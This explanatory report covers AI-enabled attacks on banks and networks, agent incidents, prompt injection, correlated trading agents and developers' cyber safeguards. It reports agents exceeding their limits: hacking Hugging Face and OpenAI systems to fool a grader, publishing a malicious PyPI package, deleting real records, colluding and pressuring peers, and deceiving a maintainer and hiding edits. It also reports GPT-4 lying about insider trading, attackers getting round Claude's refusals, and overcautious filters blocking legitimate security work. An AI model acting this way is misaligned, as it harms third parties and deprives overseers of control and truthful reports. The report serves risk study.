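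Claude flagged the work as possibly illegitimate and refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude eventually executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts after Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered the breach. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) gives an early count of at least ten affected agencies, including one financial institution.

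Some lone attackers aren't after money. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then published a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. An attacker with similar motives who hated banks wouldn't need the payment system to keep working, and might count an outage as a success.

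It is still unclear whether one person or a group attacked South Korea's banks in the autumn of 2026. Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the break-ins came to light on 30 September and exposed data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits leaked. There were no reports of stolen money or interrupted service in the first week.

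The attacker used Artex, a Chinese agent program for security testing, and models from several developers. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The best clue was a session in which the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher. The attacker had first entered a birth date that would have made the person 19, and the details could be false.

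Artex's developer stopped releasing public versions after the attacks on at least nine banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This does not affect copies people have already downloaded. In November CERT-In named Artex among the tools used in the Indian attacks.

### The 832 banned accounts

These cases are the ones investigators found most striking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so an account could score fairly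 high without a known victim.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection could explain some of this rise. Suppose Anthropic caught 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts in the first half, a higher-risk share of 33%. If it then got better at detecting higher-risk accounts and caught 250 of them in the second half, along with another 200 low-risk accounts, the share would rise to 56% even if attackers had not changed.

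Detection of dangerous accounts would have to have improved two and a half times in six months to explain the whole rise, so attackers probably did change somewhat. The researchers also saw a modest shift from writing malicious software towards activity inside victims' networks. But the sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it may overrepresent elaborate operations, which tend to leave more detail than clumsy ones.

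Most of the misuse was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. That later stage matters a great deal at a bank because the first machine an intruder reaches can seldom send payments. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

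The study ended just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In its later report, covering cases up to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models; the attackers had used weaker ones.

### What nobody can count

Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models. The Korean attacker mostly used a DeepSeek model, with others from Zhipu AI and xAI, so no single developer could have seen the whole operation. Claude Code can also run on another company's model, and CrowdStrike found that the Korean attacker had used it with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. A headline about "Claude" may therefore refer to Anthropic's program, its model or both.

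With stolen access, attackers can hide from the company that provides the model. The French-speaking activist used other customers' access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from those customers. A model running on the attacker's own computer sends nothing to its developer. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used or experimented with such models.

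Victims often can't tell whether an agent carried out a break-in. A fast series of commands suggests one, though ordinary automated tools are fast too. Attackers have no reason to explain their methods, and banks may prefer not to disclose attacks. The security firms that investigate also sell protection, and Anthropic sells models to defenders, so they have some commercial interest in publicising the threat. The known cases are best treated as a minimum for how often people misuse agents, and we can't reliably estimate from them what share of all attacks involve an agent.

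### Can a novice now attack a bank?

After the Korean break-ins, President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now use AI to "hack with ease even without specialized skills". Guru and colleagues offer some support for this claim. Among the banned accounts, the user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other parts of the score. Unskilled users could evidently get dangerous help. But the score measures how worrying an account looked, which is weak evidence of whether an attack would have worked.

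The break-ins mostly relied on old weaknesses. *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) reports that the attackers entered through loan agents' websites and that the apparent failures were ordinary security lapses. India's cybercrime centre blamed unpatched software and badly configured servers. In Mexico, updates, changed passwords and better separation between networks could have dealt with many of the flaws. Anthropic's September report lists stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and none of its cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack.

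Some of the growth in attacks also came too early for the newest agents to have caused it. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that intrusions in which a person directly operated the victim's computers had risen 43% at financial institutions over two years. For most of that time, no model could complete an attack on even the AI Security Institute's undefended test network.

These findings are consistent with the president's claim, because a novice would be most likely to succeed against old weaknesses. An agent can check a thousand firms for a known flaw and explain how to exploit it in the few that have it. But there is no good evidence that the people behind the serious cases were novices. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker in Mexico. The Korean suspect may be a security researcher, if the CV is genuine. Another group in Anthropic's report included two Chinese computing students,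 who had at least some training, and one of them had been an intern at a security company.

A novice with an agent is therefore a realistic threat to a small lender with an unpatched server, but there is much less evidence of a threat to a large bank that has fixed its known flaws. Fixing only some flaws may not protect a firm for long. Attackers in India returned to firms that had acted on earlier warnings but left gaps, and they often did so at weekends or on holidays, when fewer people were watching, according to Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026).

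## What can go wrong when an agent is connected without any bad intent?

A bank or telephone company that connects an agent to its own systems gives it valid permissions, and the agent can do damage with them even if nobody intends harm. It may take actions outside its task in order to finish it, or follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in something it reads. It may also make a decision that is sensible on its own but harmful when hundreds of other agents make it in the same minute. Overstepping is the best documented of these failures. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in at another company during a test, though no person had told them to.

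### What agents can already reach

Some investors can already let an agent trade for them. Alpaca, a US broker that caters to programmers, offers a connector through which a language model can place orders for shares, options and cryptocurrencies. In 2025, the Indian broker Zerodha hosted a connector that let a model read customers' holdings but not place orders. An agent's order still has to pass the broker's pre-trade controls, but these can't check whether the customer wanted the trade.

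*AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a BIS working paper by Aldasoro and Desai (2025), reports the best-known test in payments. They gave one of OpenAI's reasoning models a description of how much cash a bank had, which payments were waiting and what might arrive later in the day. The model recommended which payments to send and which to hold. Without any special training, it kept some cash in reserve and gave priority to urgent payments, much as a careful human cash manager would. It had no connection to a real payment system. The experiment also looked at one bank at a time, so it could not show what happens when several banks hold payments back at once.

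Telephone networks have gone furthest towards running themselves. TM Forum, an industry association, grades them from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network manages itself in all circumstances. At level 4, software makes and carries out decisions within defined areas, and China Mobile aimed to reach that level by 2025. Much of this automation follows fixed rules or uses older kinds of AI. But in 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that looks for faults in the mobile radio network and can correct them.

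On 1 August 2012, a program with valid market access lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight, then one of the largest share traders in the United States, had introduced new software that day on the servers that passed customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician had missed one of the eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new software switched on a disused function that no longer stopped when an order had been filled. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

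Nobody had broken in, and the exchanges accepted the orders because Knight was entitled to send them. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had it, which gave those servers the same fault as the eighth.

Knight's server repeated a single mistake, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle can look for a way around it. This makes an agent more useful than ordinary software but harder to predict.

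### The break-in at Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a secret string. The instructions told each agent to use one particular vulnerability and said that any other method would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

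Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents went on to discuss with one another.

One stuck agent noticed that it could leave short messages in the agents' shared store of software packages, and asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the group.

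The agents had found a shortcut to the correct flags on the first night. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the grader to check how they got each flag, so they set out to fool it and searched for anything that would reveal how it worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next two days the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how the agents got the flags, so this work could not have improved their scores.

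METR concluded that the agents joined the attack more to understand the grader than to steal answers. It had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60% mainly wanted information about the grader and roughly 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records, though the two aims were hard to separate. Many also wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". METR found no sign that the agents had mistaken the attack for part of the assignment. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

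The agents observed some limits, but inconsistently. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, and another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person). Both were working from a computer the group had already broken into. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI gives broadly similar causes: reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In one case, an agent paused because it had judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Few banks plan for one agent pressing another to proceed, but a bank with several agents from the same developer might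 need to.

These conclusions about motive come from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. METR could not rule out that the model's account was misleading. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR reported that the company removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

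### Was it foreseeable?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he describes (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

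OpenAI's chronology partly supports the state. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared package store, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The managers who dealt with that outage did not know about the message board, so nobody treated the episode as a loss of control. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

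The two sides disagree about who noticed first. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says its own security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it then traced the activity to the break-in and contacted Hugging Face. Either way, the agents had been out for days. Hugging Face had shut them out on 13 July, and they spent the next six days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained full control of a computer cluster.

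The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because no court has yet tested the claim and the state says OpenAI refused to give details of the incidents. Some may have been trivial and others as serious as the Hugging Face incident.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's four incidents began with a misconfigured network. An outside partner had built hacking exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not define which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The safeguards of the public models were off, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic counted seven runs across the four incidents, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

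In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic more or less accepted that explanation and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning the transcripts with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had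 reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let it continue, and had been reckless about harm.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An office agent that pays suppliers or closes accounts could confuse two companies in the same way, without any hacking skill. But Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

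In another incident, an internal research model broke into unrelated companies' accounts and stopped as soon as it identified them as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same moment. In the remaining incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it was unable to abort its task.

Such cases were rare in Anthropic's tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, but only 9.2 million of those had shown enough signs of internet access to merit a closer look. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated that the setting was simulated, which was true in the repeat, so Anthropic is unsure how well these rates would carry over to real systems.

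At the AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, the agents were meant to have internet access so that they could download tools. In July 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

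One of the agents tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no real-world harm. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its own incidents, but this case is a reason not to treat that as a fixed property of the model.

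AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete their task and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone. However, nobody had prohibited deception or contact with real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that the exercise had no solution within its limits. This only partly explains the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

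### From hacking tests to ordinary work

All of these agents were told to hack something, and their developers or testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, which seems right for most office work. The institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 is not a measure of the chance that a bank's agent will go wrong.

The causes that investigators identified were impossible tasks, vague limits and a great deal of time. These have little to do with hacking, and they also occur in banks and network control rooms. Suppose an agent has to send a supplier's payment by 5 p.m. and the approval system is down. A clerk would phone someone, but a persistent agent might try a different payment route or split the payment into amounts that need no approval. Any firm that gives the agent broader permissions than the task requires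 is relying on the agent's judgement about how to use them.

An agent can also do harm by generating too much traffic. Agents pursuing their tasks unintentionally knocked out OpenAI's package store this way, and a similar flood of queries could slow a bank's database or a network operator's management system even if every command were permitted.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 managed a portfolio for a fictional firm that was doing badly. The model's manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable. When a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger, GPT-4 traded on it in about three-quarters of runs, and usually gave the manager a false reason afterwards.

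GPT-4 is long out of date, and the result depended on the pressure that the researchers had written into the story. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo and OpenAI, later reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that training cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which may account for some of the improvement. The problem persists in business settings. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 justified joining a price-fixing scheme in a simulation, having earlier described the practice as unethical.

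### When a text becomes an order

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. The owner's request, a web page and a customer's email all end up in one long document, and the model has to work out from the wording which parts are instructions. People who write the web page or the email can try to make their text look like an instruction.

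Someone who tricks a chatbot without tools can make it give a misleading answer, which the user may not believe, but the same trick can make an agent with permission to trade buy shares. Suppose a fund's agent reads company announcements and buys or sells shares within a limit of $1 million. Someone plants a sentence in one announcement that leads the agent to buy $900,000 of a thinly traded stock. The order comes from the right account and login and is within the limit, so the broker's automated checks have no basis for rejecting it.

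The same applies to an agent that manages a telephone network. It has to read fault reports, customers' complaints and messages from equipment, and outsiders can influence some of that text. If the agent can also change settings, a misleading report could lead it to send a valid command through the operator's own management system. The Viasat attacker had to break into a management network to issue harmful commands, but someone who misleads an authorised agent could cause them to be sent without breaking in.

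Published tests of how often prompt injection succeeds measure different things. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and for attacks hidden in outside content. The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, meaning that the agent both carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. VentureBeat covered tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, against an attacker that adjusted each attempt to the model's responses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on its successor.

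| Model | Kind of test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden in content the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| 13 models | Public contest, harmful act also hidden from the user | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, adaptive attacker, before safeguards | 31.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
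| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | None in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |

The agents are vulnerable to attacks in the content they read. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often when the attack came through outside content as when someone typed it into the chat. Trading agents are exposed to this risk because they have to read outside content all day.

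No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a real advance, though its predecessor's 31.5% was measured without safeguards and may not be directly comparable. By the same reasoning as for the Zero Energy runs, the result is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.8%. The 2.0% success rate in the general test shows that attacks still work elsewhere. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

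A low attack success rate protects a user better than it protects a market, because an attacker can try again. At 3.77% per attempt, 18 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success (0.9623^18 ≈ 0.5). Real attempts are not independent, and in some scenarios every attack fails, while in others one succeeds quickly. None of these tests used a live brokerage account or a telephone network, so the rates show that the weakness persists but do not predict how often a fund would lose money because of it.

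Suppose 1,000 funds use the same model and all their agents read the same planted announcement. At an average rate of 3.77%, we might expect about 38 bad orders. But copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same words, so the actual number might be closer to zero or to several hundred.

### One hundred firms and a correlation

The same arithmetic applies when nobody has planted anything. Suppose each of N firms places a net order, positive for buying and negative for selling, that averages zero over time with standard deviation σ. The correlation ρ measures how closely any two firms' orders move together, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones.

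The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts. Each firm contributes σ², which makes Nσ². Each firm also forms a pair with every other firm, and these N(N − 1) pairings contribute ρσ² each. Adding them and taking the square root gives

spread of total orders = σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

With 100 firms and no correlation, most of the buying and selling cancels out, and the total has a spread of √100 × σ, or 10σ. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread rises to √(100 × 50.5) × σ, or about 71σ.

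| Correlation between firms | Spread of total orders from 100 firms | If σ is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10σ | $100 million |
| 0.05 | 24σ | $244 million |
| 0.5 | 71σ | $711 million |
| 1 | 100σ | $1 billion |

The difference is greatest for extreme days. If orders are normally distributed, net selling of $1 billion would essentially never happen when firms decide independently, but it would happen on about one day in 13 when their orders have a correlation of 0.5, even though no firm trades more than before.

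Even a small correlation matters, because there are 9,900 pairings and only 100 firms. Adding more firms doesn't help much. If firms decide independently, doubling their number to 200 raises the spread from 10σ to 14σ, but at a correlation of 0.5 the spread doubles from 71σ to 142σ. A regulator who infers from the large number of firms that the market is diverse could be badly wrong if most of them use one of three or four models.

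Nobody has published a reliable estimate of ρ for trading agents, so the 0.5 is an illustration. The formula assumes that ρ stays constant and that orders don't affect one another. In a real sell-off, the first sales push prices down and give other firms a reason to sell.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI systems can speed up a crisis without any bad intent. In a crisis, a bank or fund has to choose between staying and running, which means selling assets and withdrawing money. If others are going to run, it is better off running first. AI systems can reach that decision much faster than a committee can, so a crisis that used to develop over days or weeks might take minutes or hours. The same speed helps on a normal day, because an AI that expects others to stay will quickly buy assets that look cheap, and small shocks will fade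 sooner. Their argument therefore implies that AI would make markets calmer most of the time but make crises more severe.

This argument is theoretical, and the experimental evidence is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than human participants had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd when herding was profitable. This is good evidence against the fear that agents will simply copy one another. It does less to settle whether their trades will be correlated, because two agents that never observe each other will still sell at the same time if they run on the same model and read the same news.

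People also sell at the same time, and the flash crash of 2010 happened without language models. Whether agents make such selling worse depends on how many different models traders use, what instructions they add, and how much the information their agents read overlaps. An agent told to hold shares for ten years would react differently to the same bad news than one told to limit losses each day.

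### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs can also learn to act together to profit at everyone else's expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value. Competing traders normally trade aggressively on such information, which pushes the price towards the true value and leaves each of them with a small profit. These programs learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have by competing. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

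The researchers found two routes to this outcome. When prices were fairly free of random noise, the programs learned to use something like a threat. Each traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that another had traded aggressively, and then all of them traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to be the first to do so. When there was too much noise for that to work, the programs still traded cautiously, because each had lost money on a few aggressive trades by bad luck and stopped trying them. The researchers attribute the first route to artificial intelligence and the second to "artificial stupidity".

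When trading programs learn to collude without any agreement, other investors lose because prices carry less information. The collusion would also be hard to prosecute, because competition law usually looks for an agreement. A regulator reading the programs' code would see only a rule for learning from profits.

The programs in the study were simple learners in an artificial market, much less capable than a language model, and real markets have many more participants who could undercut a colluding group. A language-model agent already knows what collusion is and that it is illegal, which could make it less likely to collude or better at it. That knowledge did not stop Fable 5 from fixing prices. The simulated traders also had no way to communicate with one another. The agents at OpenAI were not supposed to have one either, but they built one within about a day.

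## How do developers and governments keep dangerous cyber capabilities from spreading?

Developers restrict who can use their strongest models, limit what the public versions will do, guard the model weights, and try to contain agents during tests. Governments have mostly asked for voluntary testing, although US export controls cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. These measures have probably delayed the spread of offensive capability by some months. None of them works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

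### Capability thresholds

Large developers publish safety policies that specify how dangerous a model must become before the company adds protections, a level called a capability threshold. For hacking, most companies consider whether a model can complete a whole attack without human help and whether it can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Nearly every company also treats a model's discovery of zero-days as a warning sign.

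| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could greatly strengthen or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
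| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model can build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal |

The first two entries follow the Forum's report of February 2026, and OpenAI's follow the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Anthropic had promised to study the ability in its entry, but a model that reached it did not automatically have to get stronger protections. Anthropic rewrote its policy later in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons, not hacking.

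These definitions leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as a well-protected target. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in every run, which looks like OpenAI's High level. Whether it is close to Critical depends on how it would do against real critical systems defended by people, and no public test has measured that. The policies also focus on how much a model helps beginners. They generally set no threshold for help to skilled, well-funded groups, though the Forum notes that such groups may be able to do the most harm.

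The policies are voluntary, so a company can rewrite a threshold that becomes inconvenient. It can also do more than its policy requires. Anthropic, for example, clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought a pause was appropriate.

### Misuse safeguards

Anthropic described a typical set of safeguards in 2024, when it was planning protections mainly against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Small models called classifiers check each request and the main model's answer as it is being written, so they can stop the answer partway. Afterwards, a model that is cheap to run scans the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff retrain the classifiers when they learn of a new way around them.

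Requests about hacking are harder to filter than requests about weapons, because a bank's engineer and a thief may both ask a model to look for security flaws in the same payment software. Suppose a million requests a day involve security work and one in a thousand comes from an attacker. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 2% of the others would block 950 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in 22 would be harmful. If the developer loosened the filter to block fewer legitimate requests, more harmful ones would get through.

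Anthropic has chosen to accept many false alarms. Its generally available models block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to reduce how often they interrupt ordinary secure programming, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer at a small bank who has not been vetted therefore gets limited help with cyber work from these models.

Monitoring creates another conflict with banks. To look for misuse after the fact, a developer usually has to keep a record of what customers typed, and a bank may not want another company to store its source code or a list of its unrepaired flaws. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that automatically monitors business customers' use for misuse without retaining their data. If a developer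 deletes everything, investigators have less evidence to work with when they learn of an attack later.

Safeguards have been improving, but they could still be bypassed in some way on every system the AI Security Institute had tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Anthropic's view of its filters has changed several times. In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release of models like Mythos would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. About a week later, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the filters were deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate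 security work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks for the company's next model, to give researchers time to work on security and alignment.

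The pause is good evidence that Anthropic takes the weakness of its filters seriously, because delaying a product costs it money. But the pause leaves existing models on sale, and competitors are free to continue. Amodei presented the delay partly as an attempt to persuade them to support a wider halt.

### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

If public models refuse most security work, defenders need another way to get help. Anthropic and OpenAI both settled on trusted access, which gives verified defenders a model with fewer restrictions, but they started with opposite approaches.

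Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and let the members of Project Glasswing use it only for defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the members would get up to $100 million in free usage, then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June the company released two versions of its next model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards in place, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to selected defenders.

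OpenAI had introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Glasswing. It released GPT-5.5 to everyone and let people who passed checks on their identity and trustworthiness use it with fewer refusals. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had mainly trained this version to refuse legitimate security work less often, and Yong notes that the company did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5.

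| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 7 April 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Public version in April 2026 | None of Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, with safeguards |
| Who could join | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Users who passed OpenAI's checks |
| What members gained | A stronger model than the public had | Fewer refusals from a similar model |

The two companies' access policies have since become more alike. In late June OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product in August, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a verification programme through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's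 members to the level called Specialized Access.

Trusted access stops strangers from simply signing up for the less restricted model. It protects much less against a dishonest employee or a stolen login at a trusted organisation. Suppose 200 organisations each give 20 people access, and attackers have a one in a thousand chance of taking over any given account during a year. We would then expect them to take over four of the 4,000 accounts each year. Admitting more defenders therefore makes monitoring more important, even if every one of them is honest.

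### Who was admitted

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. By late April, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had confirmed that they had access to Mythos, and people familiar with the matter said that Bank of America and Citigroup did too (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, 2026). Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access.

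Some of the excluded banks questioned whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. They included the New York Stock Exchange, the international payment-messaging service Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They also included communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Admitting these companies at least partly addressed the mobile industry's complaint from the spring.

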